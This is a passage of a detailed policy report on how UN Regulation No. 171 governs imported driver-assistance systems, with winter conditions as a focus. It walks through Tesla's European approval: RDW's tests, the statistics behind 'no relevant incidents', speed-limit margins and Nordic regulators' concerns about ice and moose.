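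An authority has to convert the manufacturer's declared speeds before using them for winter. For a stationary car ahead, the manufacturer declares the highest speed from which the system avoids a collision by braking at no more than 5 m/s², and a second speed for harder braking. If the system always starts braking at the same distance, the speed from which it can stop is proportional to the square root of the deceleration. A declared 100 km/h at 5 m/s² then becomes about 71 km/h on snow that allows 2.5 m/s², and about 45 km/h on ice that allows 1 m/s². The manufacturer does not have to declare these lower speeds, and the true speeds may be lower still because snowfall can delay detection.

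Other parts of the declaration transfer more easily. The manufacturer states how far away the system can respond to a motorcycle behind, ahead or to the side, and which conditions shorten that range. For each road event on a list, such as roadworks or a railway crossing, it also states whether the system cannot respond, responds once it detects the event, or warns the driver early. Regulators in a country with many unguarded crossings could check the entry for railway crossings before anyone uses the system near one in fog.

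### Boundaries the car cannot detect

When the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a controllable way. If it recognises a boundary ahead, it must warn the driver in good time. The system can recognise some boundaries from a map alone, such as the end of a motorway. Ice is much harder to recognise, and a manufacturer might declare it as a boundary although the car cannot detect it until a wheel slips.

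Paragraph 5.3.5.4 requires the manufacturer to document every declared boundary that the system cannot detect and to convince the authority that this limitation does not affect safe operation. The manufacturer must also describe what the system does if it stays active beyond a boundary, and demonstrate this "where reasonable".

This may be the most useful duty in the regulation for an importing country, because a manufacturer can avoid a lot of testing by declaring narrow boundaries. If those boundaries exclude heavy snow, the manufacturer doesn't have to show that the system works in it. But drivers can still use the system in heavy snow unless the car detects the snow and switches the system off. In a country where a fifth of all driving takes place on snow, there could then be no evidence that the system works for a large share of its actual use.

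UNECE does not define an adequate justification. An authority should ask for figures if a manufacturer argues that drivers will see snow and switch the system off, since the manufacturer's own fleet data could show how often people in cold countries leave it on. A better justification would be that the system reduces speed whenever the temperature is near freezing, which an inspector can check in an afternoon. The authority must also test whether a driver can control some situations at the system's limits. UNECE's examples include an object that is difficult to detect, which could be a moose at dusk.

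### Material that stays with the manufacturer

Annex 3 divides the documentation into two parts. One is a formal package that the authority receives. It covers the system's functions and components, outlines its software, and lists every variable the system senses, with each variable's working range and effect on the car's behaviour. This package must remain available for at least ten years after vehicle production ends.

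The manufacturer keeps the second part, which UNECE treats as confidential intellectual property, and must retain it for the same ten years. It contains the analysis of how the system behaves when a fault or hazard occurs. Inspectors assess it together with the validation plans and results, and may read it at the time of approval, for example in the company's engineering offices.

This division makes it harder for other countries to assess an imported system. A system can misread a foreign road without any fault in its hardware or software, so the analysis of that hazard belongs in the confidential part. After an approval, other countries receive a form with the software identifier, the test report number and a list of the documents in the approval file. They can request those documents, but the approving authority cannot pass on analysis that it read in an office and never held. A Finnish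 engineer who wanted to know how many kilometres of driving in snow the validation results were based on would have to ask the manufacturer, which has no express duty to answer.

The inspection can be fairly light. The authority must simulate a failure in at least one unit of the system, but UNECE tells it not to test several failures at once. Slush that freezes over a camera and a radar at the same time would look much like a double failure. However, the manufacturer must document how the car stays safe when ice or water affects the system, and the model assessment form has a line for this, so an authority can at least ask about it.

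### Foreign traffic rules

UNECE relies on the driver where a system cannot follow a country's traffic rules, but what the system must do depends on who starts a manoeuvre. If the driver commands the manoeuvre, the system only assists and does not have to ensure that it is legal. If the system proposes the manoeuvre and the driver confirms, the system must aim not to propose anything that breaks a rule or ignores a sign. If the system starts the manoeuvre itself, it must be designed to follow national traffic rules. The original text left the detailed requirements for such manoeuvres blank, and later amendments added them.

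A system that turns at junctions must also be designed to respond to traffic lights and stop signs, and must aim to respect right of way. Belgian law determines the correct response to a red light in Belgium, and the regulation leaves it to the manufacturer to find out what that response is.

The system may never assist above the highest speed limit of the country in which the car is travelling. Its software must therefore identify the country, and a manufacturer could use the same information to change the system's other rules when the car crosses a border.

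The declaration of capability includes a form for traffic rules, with the question "Will the system be designed to obey this rule?" The printed examples include yielding when turning at a junction and not crossing a solid line. The manufacturer adds any other rules and may, but doesn't have to, specify that performance differs by country. A Finnish authority therefore can't tell from a "yes" beside yielding whether the system gives way to traffic from the right at an unmarked junction. Local experts could find out such things with little effort by sending the manufacturer a list of perhaps thirty national rules and asking for a yes or no to each.

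### What the regulation does not expressly require

The original text does not expressly require the company to state where it recorded its training data or how the system performed in each country. The table compares these points with other questions a local authority would want to ask.

| Question | Express duty to answer? | Provision that an authority could use |
|---|---|---|
| Which declared boundaries can the system not detect? | Yes | Boundary documentation |
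| Does it keep steering when snow hides the markings? | Partly: the manufacturer states which other cues the system uses | System information data |
| Does it give way to traffic from the right? | Only in general terms, unless the manufacturer lists the rule | Declaration of capability |
| Where did the company record its training data? | No | Duty to identify the software design methods and tools |
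| How many kilometres of validation took place on snow, or in this country? | No | Inspection of validation plans and results |
| How often do drivers intervene, by country and weather? | No | Extra items in the yearly report, if the manufacturer agrees |
| Does the attention monitor work in winter darkness? | Partly: the manufacturer gives evidence that it works, with no breakdown by light | Audit of driver monitoring |

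Inspection of the validation plan is the strongest of these provisions because the authority must judge whether the plan is suitable. It could reasonably find a plan without any driving on snow unsuitable for a system whose boundaries include snow. Another authority could accept the same plan, and its approval would be just as valid.

The origin of the training data matters less than the results, since a system might drive well in Finland without any Finnish training data, or badly despite having plenty. The authority needs the information mainly to keep its test routes separate from the streets on which the system trained, and to identify conditions that the data hardly covers. NHTSA asked Tesla for similar details after nine crashes, but an approval authority could ask before the first sale.

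### Crash notices and the yearly report

After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical occurrence it becomes aware of. A safety-critical occurrence is a collision in which someone needed medical assistance or an airbag or similar protection deployed. The duty applies if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. A car that slides off an icy road into a soft snowbank, with nobody hurt and no airbag deployed, does not count.

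The first notice may contain only basic facts such as the place, time and type of crash. The manufacturer then investigates whether the system was involved and reports the result, along with any planned remedy. If a remedy is needed, the authority must inform all other approval authorities.

Authorities can exchange these reports through DETA, an online database of type-approval documents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UNECE's World Forum adopted guidance on this as a new annex, with the support of all 41 parties present, out of the 61 that apply the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Austria's representative complained at the World Forum that some of DETA's information on type approvals was incomplete.

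At least once a year, the manufacturer must also report:

- safety-critical occurrences known to it
- the number of equipped vehicles, and the total distance driven with the system active and passive
- how often the car began its emergency response because the driver had stopped reacting
- how often the system switched itself off, separated into failures, exceeded boundaries and other causes
- the share of the distance driven with a driver-set speed above the limit that the system had recognised

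This list omits driver interventions, although they are the most common sign that a supervised system has made a mistake. It also omits any breakdown by country, weather or light.

In a hypothetical example, a fleet drives 500 million km in a year with the system active and has 100 safety-critical occurrences, or 0.2 per million km. One northern country accounts for 10 million km and eight of the occurrences, or 0.8 per million km, four times the fleet average. If the country's true rate were the fleet average, eight or more occurrences would happen by chance only about once in 900 such years. The approving authority could count the eight from the crash notices, which give locations, but it could not calculate the local rate because the yearly report gives only the fleet's total distance. The manufacturer could fix this by adding a column for the distance driven in each country.

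Several governments have tried to improve the reporting. The Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the UK jointly asked in January 2025 for information on experience with systems already in use, and Germany and the UK proposed changes to the performance reports that July, according to a GlobalAutoRegs document list. An April 2026 proposal, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would amend the paragraph on yearly reports, among others, and clarify how manufacturers track manoeuvres that the system starts.

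According to GlobalAutoRegs, China and Norway asked in January 2026 for evidence that earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and the chair of UNECE's working party replied that safety data from all delegations would be welcome. This reply suggests that the yearly reports had not given the people who write the rules a common understanding of how the systems perform. Finland and Sweden also cannot settle the matter alone, because only the EU can negotiate these amendments on their behalf, according to the European Commission (2025).

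### When the software changes

Each approved system needs an identifier, the R171SWIN, for the software relevant to its approval. The approval form includes instructions for reading it, so an inspector or crash investigator can check which approved software a car is running. If the identifier is not stored in the car, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the authority. The manufacturer must also comply with UN Regulation No. 156 on how companies manage software updates.

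The manufacturer must notify the approving authority of every modification of the vehicle type. The authority may then extend the approval, demand further tests or decide on a new approval. UNECE defines the type by essential aspects such as the characteristics and design of the system. It does not specify whether retraining a network without changing its structure counts as a modification, so in practice the manufacturer is the first to decide whether it does.

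When a vendor updates a system, the authority should ask for a list of the recorded scenes that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. This list matters most for end-to-end networks, because further training on Norwegian winter roads changes weights that the car also uses in Spain. Suppose the old version handles 960 of 1,000 recorded scenes correctly and the new one handles 970. The new version may have fixed 35 scenes and broken 25 others, and those 25 may all come from one country.

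After approval, checks happen less often than software releases. The approving authority may inspect production at any time, but normally does so every two years. A British proposal from May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to show at least every three years that their safety management system still complies. A safety management system is the set of company processes for finding and controlling risks, including in cars already on the road. Such a review would be useful, but it would examine the company's procedures, not how the latest software release behaves.

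### Other national routes

China's representative told UNECE's working party in January 2026 that China was watching the UN regulation closely while developing its own standard. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the Chinese standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets separate requirements for basic single-lane systems, basic multi-lane systems and those that follow a navigation route. It also covers data recording, the manufacturer's safety processes and user training.

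*组合驾驶辅助系统安全国家标准发布* ("National safety standard for combined driver-assistance systems released") (唐, 2026) reports that the standard, GB 47955-2026, combines track tests, road tests and document inspection. Its requirements also reflect the characteristics of Chinese road traffic. A national standard can do this more easily than an international one, though a foreign manufacturer may have to repeat work already done for a UN approval.

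China also appears stricter about updates. In City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association claims that any update affecting "autonomous driving control" needs safety validation, including road tests. He was discussing both this standard and a separate one for automated driving, so it is unclear how far the claim applies to driver assistance. China already had a general standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, and in 2025 the authorities told manufacturers to file updates with the industry ministry before releasing them.

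The United States relies on self-certification, so it has no approval file, and none of its federal safety standards sets performance requirements for a system that steers through city traffic. Disclosure starts with crash reports. Under NHTSA's standing general order, as amended in June 2025, a manufacturer must report a crash if a Level 2 system was engaged within the previous 30 seconds and the outcome was serious enough, such as a death or an airbag deployment. The report is due within five days.

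The American time window is six times as long as the UN one. If a driver switches the system off six seconds before an impact, when a car travelling at 100 km/h is still about 170 metres away, the manufacturer would have to report the crash in the United States but not under the UN regulation. The UN rule is broader in another way, because it counts a system that is on standby and not steering. NHTSA publishes the American reports as data files, although companies can ask it to withhold the software version and the description of the crash.

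Under its free-trade agreement with the United States, South Korea accepts American-built cars that meet US federal standards. In November 2025 the two governments agreed to remove a cap of 50,000 such cars a year per manufacturer. Tesla introduced its supervised system in South Korea that month on American-built cars, while its Chinese-built cars had to wait. The place of manufacture therefore determined which cars could use the system on Korean roads, although it does not affect how well the software interprets Korean junctions.

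Australia checks new models against its national design rules. When Tesla released its system there in September 2025, no rule specifically covered supervised driving on city streets, so the company did not need a dedicated approval, even though Australians drive on the left. Japan and the UK belong to the 1958 Agreement, and both commented on the draft of the second series of amendments. India does not belong to the agreement, and its agencies test vehicles against national standards, which so far treat functions such as emergency braking and lane-departure warning separately.

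| Route | Who tests before sale | On whose roads | What the authority receives | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Manufacturer, then the approving authority | Those of at least one country of operation | Formal file, access to confidential analysis, crash notices, yearly report | Driver information |
| China, from 2027 | Manufacturer and official assessors | Presumably Chinese roads | Documents and test results | List of approved models, some crash findings |
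| United States | Manufacturer | Its own choice | Crash reports, answers to investigators | Crash data with some fields withheld, investigation and recall files |
| South Korea, for US-certified cars | Manufacturer | Its own choice | American certification | Recall notices |
| Japan and the UK, for UN approvals they accept | Approving authority, possibly abroad | Possibly none of their own | Approval form, other documents on request | Driver information |
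| Australia | Manufacturer, against national design rules | No local road test required for this kind of system | Evidence for the design rules that apply | Approval register, recall notices |
| India | National test agencies, function by function | Mostly test tracks | Test reports for each function | Standards |

Manufacturers of fully automated vehicles have to explain more. The UN regulation for these vehicles, adopted on 24 June 2026, uses a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The manufacturer must support it with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, as UN News (2026) reports. China's standard for automated driving also includes a safety-case review, along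 with a company assessment and confirmatory tests, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

The manufacturer of a DCAS submits a safety concept, which explains the protective measures in the system's design. The manufacturer doesn't have to argue step by step why results from one country should hold in another. Omitting that argument seems reasonable for a simple lane-keeping system under close supervision, but less so for one that drives across a whole city. Norway has similarly warned that the latest amendments may bring DCAS too close to automated driving.

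### How much to publish

Under the UN regulation, the manufacturer must publish free, non-technical information on the system's capabilities, limitations and boundaries, and may not mislead customers about them. It does not have to publish a failure rate, a crash count or any test results.

Manufacturers have good reasons to keep some material secret. The hazard analysis covers cyber-attacks, so publishing it could help attackers. It also contains engineering work that a competitor could copy. Engineers might also write down fewer internal concerns if all of them became public. Aviation handles this by keeping voluntary safety reports confidential while publishing accident investigations.

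These reasons apply much less to results. If a competitor learns that a system needs an intervention every 2,000 km on snow, it learns nothing about how to build a better one. The competitor could also buy the car and measure the rate itself. The figure isn't a trade secret just because it might embarrass the manufacturer or reduce its sales.

A stronger objection is that raw crash counts are misleading. A company whose cars transmit detailed crash data will report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. It may also have sold more cars, and in places with worse weather. These differences are a reason to publish the distance driven in each condition next to the crash count, and to describe how the company learns of crashes. For a small country with three crashes in a year, the authority could combine several years of data so that nobody can identify the people involved.

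Published crash investigations can also expose weaknesses in another country's rules. City News Service describes a crash in China's Jiangxi province in October 2025, in which a car using driver assistance hit a broken-down lorry, killing a family of three. The driver had taken his hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and investigators blamed over-reliance and distraction. People outside the investigation can compare this case with the original UN regulation only because the 13-second figure was published. The regulation requires a visual request to hold the wheel after five seconds, or ten if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A sound or vibration need not follow for another ten seconds. A driver could therefore have his hands off for 13 seconds with only a visual reminder, unless the car also detected that he was looking away.

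If an authority publishes its test routes, a manufacturer can tune its system to them. The authority can measure this tuning by dividing its routes at random into two groups and publishing only one. Suppose a system then correctly handles 98% of 400 scenes on the published routes and 91% of 400 on the secret ones. If the scenes are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap of 7. The authority should publish the 91% figure, because it is the better estimate of how the system will perform elsewhere in the country.

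A country that applies the UN regulation generally cannot make such figures a condition for recognising another country's approval. The approving authority is much better placed to obtain them, especially before it issues the certificate.

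## Tesla's application in Europe, step by step

Tesla's driver-assistance system in Europe is the best-documented case of such a system being imported. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it for motorways and city streets on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of tests and analysis, as Reuters' *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* (2026) reports. Tesla called the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised) at the time and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Dutch drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road.

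### An approval with an exemption

RDW approved the system under UN Regulation No. 171, but that regulation does not allow everything the system does. For the rest, RDW used Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's type-approval law, which lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing requirements. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains that the applicant must demonstrate at least the level of safety and environmental protection that those requirements provide.

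The main conflict is that existing rules allow hands-free driving only on motorways, while Tesla's system also allows it on other roads. When the system can't reliably determine the speed limit, it may adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic, which the rules don't allow either. Traficom adds that some exemptions were needed only because the rules describe separate systems working side by side, while Tesla uses a single end-to-end system.

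Amendments to the UN regulation that will apply in the EU from January 2027 permit more than the earlier text. According to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD): UE verso l’ok* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels road safety campaign group, argues that manufacturers should use these rules and points to a Mercedes-Benz system that needs no exemption. But ETSC's letter to the Dutch authority, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), says Tesla's system appears to go beyond even the amended rules.

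### National recognition and the EU vote

The Dutch approval is provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands. Other EU countries may recognise it before the EU decides, and by early December eleven had done so: Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Italy, the latest and largest of them, recognised it on 19 November. The approval permits hands-free driving in the Netherlands, but Italy's transport ministry says that drivers in Italy must keep their hands on the wheel.

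To make the approval valid throughout the EU, the European Commission needs the support of the Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles, where each member state has a representative. At least 55% of the states, or 15 of the 27, must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The table shows the arithmetic in Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026).

| States in favour | Number | Share of EU population |
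|---|---|---|
| The twelve that already allow the system | 12 | 28.6% |
| The same, with Germany | 13 | 47.1% |
| The same, with Germany and France | 14 | 62.4% |
| Required | 15 | 65% |

Germany announced its support in October. France followed on 4 December, according to Reuters' *La France va soutenir l'autorisation de la technologie d'aide à la conduite*. If all fourteen vote yes, one more state with at least about 2.6% of the EU's population, or nearly 12 million people, would be enough. Of the remaining thirteen, only Spain, Poland and Romania are that large. Clubic's *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* reports that Spain's position is still unknown. The count assumes that every state that has recognised the approval will vote for it, but recognition does not oblige a state to do so, as Traficom has stressed for Finland.

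As of early December 2026, the committee had not voted. It discussed the application in June and October, then moved its 1 December meeting to 15 December, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026). The draft agenda allows half an hour for the application "with possible vote", so the committee could still postpone its decision. Approval looks likely, because ETSC knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected and says that the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority.

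If the committee rejects the proposal, the Netherlands must withdraw its approval within six months, and the national recognitions will also end. If it accepts, the approval should take effect across the EU about three weeks later, as Tesla Mag's *La Finlande autorise le FSD de Tesla* (2026) reports, citing Traficom. The Commission must then adapt the general rules to the new technology, so the evidence for Tesla's system may set the standard for all other manufacturers. Traficom expects the rule change to take around two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology.

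### What RDW tested

In June, after a debate in the Dutch parliament, the RDW published the main figures in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It had tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and in varied, sometimes extreme weather. It had carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and used data from 1.8 million km driven with the system in Europe. Its data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis and checked how the company had collected the data.

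Press reports in April gave a lower distance. Readit's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD* mentions 1.6 million km and more than 400 individual requirements. That distance is almost exactly a million miles, so it may be rounded. The difference hardly affects what the data can show.

A thousand runs are far more than the two per scenario that the UN regulation requires for the authority's own base tests. If all had succeeded and they were a random sample of driving, the failure rate would probably be below 0.3%. But RDW has not published how many succeeded or how it divided them among scenarios and conditions. If 1,000 runs were spread evenly over 50 combinations of scenario, light and weather, each combination would get 20, and 20 straight passes would show only that its success rate is probably at least 86%.

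RDW also compared test cars using the system in Europe with the most recent Tesla models without it. This baseline is sensible because both groups have similar brakes and emergency systems. Comparing the test cars with the average car on the road would mix the effects of this equipment with those of the driving software.

The drivers were probably less comparable. Customers in Europe could not yet use the system, so Tesla's own test drivers presumably supervised most of the 1.8 million km, as they did under the test permits that Traficom issued in Finland. The comparison may therefore show only that the system is safe when expert drivers supervise it, not when ordinary owners do.

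The distance is also short for comparing crashes. Suppose recent Teslas without the system have one collision with an airbag deployment every 2 million km. Equally safe test cars would average 0.9 such collisions over 1.8 million km, with a 41% chance of having none. Cars that were twice as dangerous would still have a 17% chance of having none. If RDW's comparison was precise, it must therefore have relied on more frequent events, such as hard braking or corrections by the driver, but RDW has not said which.

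In its April account, RDW says that European and American cars use different software versions and stresses that the two are not directly comparable. This is a fair answer to critics who cite the American investigations into crashes in poor visibility. But it also means that Tesla's enormous American mileage can't serve as evidence for the European version.

### Applying the rule of three to 24 million kilometres

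By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval, "without any relevant incidents", in RDW's words. By the rule of three, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

3 / 24,000,000 km = 0.125 per million km,

or one relevant incident every 8 million km.

RDW's statement does not define "relevant incident", so it isn't clear what this limit applies to. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* raises the question of what the non-relevant incidents were. The term has at least three possible meanings, which lead to very different conclusions.

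| If "relevant incident" means | Assumed rate for ordinary driving | Expected in 24 million km | Chance of none at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death | 5 per billion km | 0.12 | 89% |
| Any collision with an airbag deployment | 0.5 per million km | 12 | About 6 in a million |
| A collision that the authority attributes to the system | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

If the term means a death, the record provides almost no evidence of how safe the system is. Even a system ten times as deadly as ordinary driving would have a 30% chance of causing no deaths over this distance.

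If it means any airbag deployment, the record looks implausibly good, because other drivers run into cars that are doing nothing wrong, and no driving software prevents all of those collisions. The last meaning therefore seems the most plausible. In that case the figure depends on how investigators divide the blame between the system and a driver who should have intervened, and nobody outside RDW and Tesla can repeat that judgment.

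The distance is ambiguous too. It averages 600 km per car in a little over two months, or about 9 km a day, which is much less than most cars cover. Perhaps RDW counted only driving with the system on, or many owners received the software late. If the system was on for only half the distance, the upper limit on the incident rate doubles to one every 4 million km.

However the 24 million km are defined, they were all driven between 10 April and mid-June, so they include practically no driving on snow or ice and relatively little in the dark.

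### "Safer" in April, "at least as safe" in June

In April, RDW wrote that continuous, strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, RDW gave the same reason but concluded only that the system was "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems". RDW did not explain the change.

These claims need different evidence. Suppose dangerous events are 0.9 times as frequent with the system as with its competitors, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.15. The system may be better, but an authority cannot claim that it is, because the interval includes 1. The authority could call the system at least as safe only if it had decided beforehand to tolerate a rate up to 15% higher. RDW has not published a ratio or a tolerated margin.

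The June wording is closer to the legal test, since Article 39 requires equivalence, not improvement. The wording may therefore have changed to match what Tesla had to prove all along, not because the authority had found new problems.

Neither statement compares the system with a person driving without assistance. ETSC told transport ministers in June that independent research had found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. A system could be as safe as its competitors and still be no safer than an attentive driver in a car with automatic emergency braking.

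RDW's reason also concerns how the system should work rather than how often it crashed. Monitoring can reduce the share of errors that drivers miss only if it recognises inattention. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that an American congressman has asked the US regulator whether Tesla's monitoring works. The European version may be stricter, but on 16 November RDW approved an update with earlier attention warnings and measures against misuse, which suggests that the version it approved in April could be improved.

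### The claim about crashes in America

Tesla also told regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands that, in the United States, cars using its system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. In *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, Stan (2026) reports that independent researchers told Reuters such figures amounted to misleading marketing. One of their objections was that the claim assumes Teslas with the system would replace every vehicle on American roads, and that each would be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced.

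A sevenfold difference in crash rates can arise even if the driving software has no effect. In an invented example, owners use the system mainly on roads with half the usual crash rate, and their newer cars crash half as often as average on any road. If the company also counts only crashes above a certain severity while the national figures include milder ones, that could add another factor of 1.75. The combined difference is then 2 × 2 × 1.75 = 7.

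*Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that experts who examined Tesla's own study for Reuters said in October that it provided no evidence that the system saves lives. The study therefore can't be used to determine whether it does, but this doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

RDW replied that it did not rely only on the manufacturer's information. Its comparison with similar Teslas in Europe avoids the worst faults of the American comparison, so the researchers' criticism does not invalidate the Dutch approval. But RDW has not published the result of its comparison, while Tesla has been free to publicise the American one.

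### Speeding

Speed became the main obstacle to an EU decision. The approved system originally let drivers set it to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. Sweden's Transport Administration wrote that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, according to TechCentral.ie. France objected to the 50% margin in July, and doubted that the system kept drivers attentive enough at junctions and roundabouts.

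Germany's transport ministry, led by Steffen Bilger, negotiated a compromise with Tesla under which the system could drive up to 10% above the speed limit. On 6 October Bilger said he would push for fast approval across the EU. His ministry also considered the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading. On 3 November RDW approved the new name and the lower margin, which now resets to zero each time the car starts, as Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports. RDW called these changes minor and said it had found no undesirable effect on how the car drives.

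The margin has been cut from 50% to 10%, which lowers the highest speed it allows under a 30 km/h limit from 45 to 33 km/h. ETSC still objects, arguing that the UN regulation forbids any preset margin, however small, that makes the system exceed a limit it has detected. That reading of the rule seems right, although Article 39 exists to permit exceptions.

The compromise also weakens Tesla's argument for the margin. The company told regulators that drivers need it when the system misreads a limit and would otherwise go too slowly. If the system reads 30 km/h where the limit is 50, a 50% margin allows 45 km/h, which is nearly enough, but a 10% margin allows only 33. The remaining argument, that a car driving exactly at the limit may hold up speeding traffic, is a weaker reason for an authority to approve speeding.

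A cap on the margin doesn't prevent speeding when the system reads a speed limit as higher than it is. SicurAUTO.it describes a July test in Brussels by Johanna.be, a Belgian road-safety organisation. In 30 km/h zones, the system exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches, with an average speed of 44 km/h. The old margin permitted 45 km/h, so some of the speeding may have come from the setting. But the car also often displayed the wrong limit. A system that mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone can still drive at 55 km/h under the new cap.

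The test covered only 29 stretches, so even if they were a random sample of such streets, the true share with speeding could be anywhere from about 36% to 74%. Still, it found a frequent fault in a capital city, and an authority could repeat the test at little cost.

### Ice, moose and free hands

Regulators in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway had reservations about the system, including how it would handle icy roads, according to EVMagz. Nordic officials had also raised concerns about moose. In April, the Norwegian Public Roads Administration warned that the committee might postpone its vote if many questions still lacked satisfactory answers, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Norway Update* (2026). Norway has no vote because it is not in the EU.

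Traficom described the problem in the most detail. In June it viewed the system positively overall. Tests and experience elsewhere suggested that cars using it could cope with difficult weather and did not need to identify lane markings. But Traficom doubted whether a driver could correct a sudden mistake on a slippery road at high speed. A driver whose hands are free must first move them to the wheel, which may be turning, while still watching the traffic. Some Teslas also have an unusually shaped wheel that may be harder to grab.

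At 80 km/h, a car travels 22 metres for every second a driver needs to take hold of the wheel. RDW's argument about strict monitoring addresses only part of the objection, because a camera can confirm that the driver is looking at the road but can't shorten that delay. Italy's rule that drivers keep their hands on the wheel deals with the delay more directly.

On a slippery road, the speed margin makes the stopping distance even longer. On packed snow that allows braking at 2.5 m/s², a car needs 99 metres to stop from 80 km/h and 120 metres from 88 km/h. At 120 km/h, which the old margin would have allowed on the same road, it needs 222 metres. The system adapts to the situation, so it wouldn't necessarily have driven that fast, but Traficom pointed out that this does not rule out speeding.

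Overtaking was another concern, because many Finnish highways have two-way traffic, speed limits between 60 and 100 km/h, and bends and hills that block the view. Tesla's manual says that the system does not work optimally on roads with sharp curves, yet the system overtakes on such roads. The Netherlands has few hills on which to test overtaking.

On 10 November, Traficom recognised the Dutch approval. Its expert Jukka Juhola said that the system's design and assessment had taken winter conditions into account well, but that snow, slush or dirt on the cameras could limit it. Dawn.fi's *Teslan Avustettu ajo sai luvan Suomen teille* (2026) adds that covered cameras may stop it working. The system should switch off when its cameras are blocked, provided that the driver gets enough warning. The risk is greater when the cameras are clean but the system cannot recognise ice on the road.

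Juhola's statement is the best public evidence that the file covers winter, because his agency had spent months questioning both Tesla and RDW and had no obvious reason to be lenient. But he gave no figures, and the publicly known changes between June and November were to the name and the speed margin. Traficom has not said publicly which answers settled its questions about slippery bends and overtaking.

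### Countries and seasons beyond the Dutch record

The published evidence is strongest for Dutch roads from spring to early summer. For other countries, it consists mainly of the 1.8 million km of European data, for which RDW has not published a breakdown by country. AutoSpies' *BREAKING! France Flips To Yes* (2026) reports that France also commissioned road tests from UTAC, a testing organisation, which carried them out in August and September. These tests may provide a lot of evidence about French roundabouts but none about Alpine roads in January.

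In the Brussels test, the car tried to overtake cyclists in cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids overtaking them. Dutch law has no equivalent general ban, so a car that drives acceptably in a Dutch cycle street could break the law in a Belgian one (concept shift). Belgium recognised the Dutch approval anyway. A longer record in the Netherlands wouldn't reveal this fault, because the same manoeuvre can be legal there.

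Traficom wanted Finnish drivers to get used to the system before the worst of the winter, Juhola told Reuters, according to Fakti.bg's *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving*. This is reasonable for individual drivers, who would otherwise have to learn the system while dealing with black ice. It also means that ordinary owners will do much of the snow driving that could show whether the approval was justified.

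Finland has about 6,500 compatible cars by Traficom's count. If each drove 9 km a day with the system, as in the Dutch figures, they would cover about 7 million km between December and March. If no airbags deployed, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the deployment rate at about 0.42 per million km, just below the rate assumed earlier for ordinary driving. One winter could therefore produce useful evidence about Finland as a whole. It would show much less about thin ice, because if 4% of the distance were on thin ice, the limit there would be about 11 per million km.

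Someone has to collect these figures by country. RDW has for the time being increased Tesla's mandatory reporting from once a year to once a month, so a serious problem in November can be reported before the following autumn. But it has not said whether the reports separate Finnish driving from Dutch driving. At a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse in-service data for countries that adopt its approval. According to ETSC, RDW answered that it would contact the authorities in such a country to discuss any situations that arose there. That arrangement suits individual crashes but is less suited to detecting that a system needs correcting four times as often on snow, since no single correction would count as a situation.

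### The unpublished file

RDW's test criteria and results are not public, and the EU committee meets in private. RDW says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it and that the law limits what it can publish. Popa reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed. The French transport minister said that tests and changes made at France's request had convinced his ministry, but Lautier points out in *Tesla FSD : feu vert de la France avant le vote européen* that the minister published neither the test protocol nor a description of the changes.

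Other authorities know more than the public does. Traficom reviewed approval documents together with Tesla and RDW, and member states can question the Dutch authority in the committee. The public's lack of information therefore doesn't show that the file is weak, but it prevents independent researchers from checking the statistical analysis for errors, as they did with Tesla's American figures. They also can't tell whether "extreme" weather meant heavy rain near Rotterdam or a snowstorm in Lapland, because RDW's explanations from April and June don't mention snow or ice. The explanations don't mention animals either.

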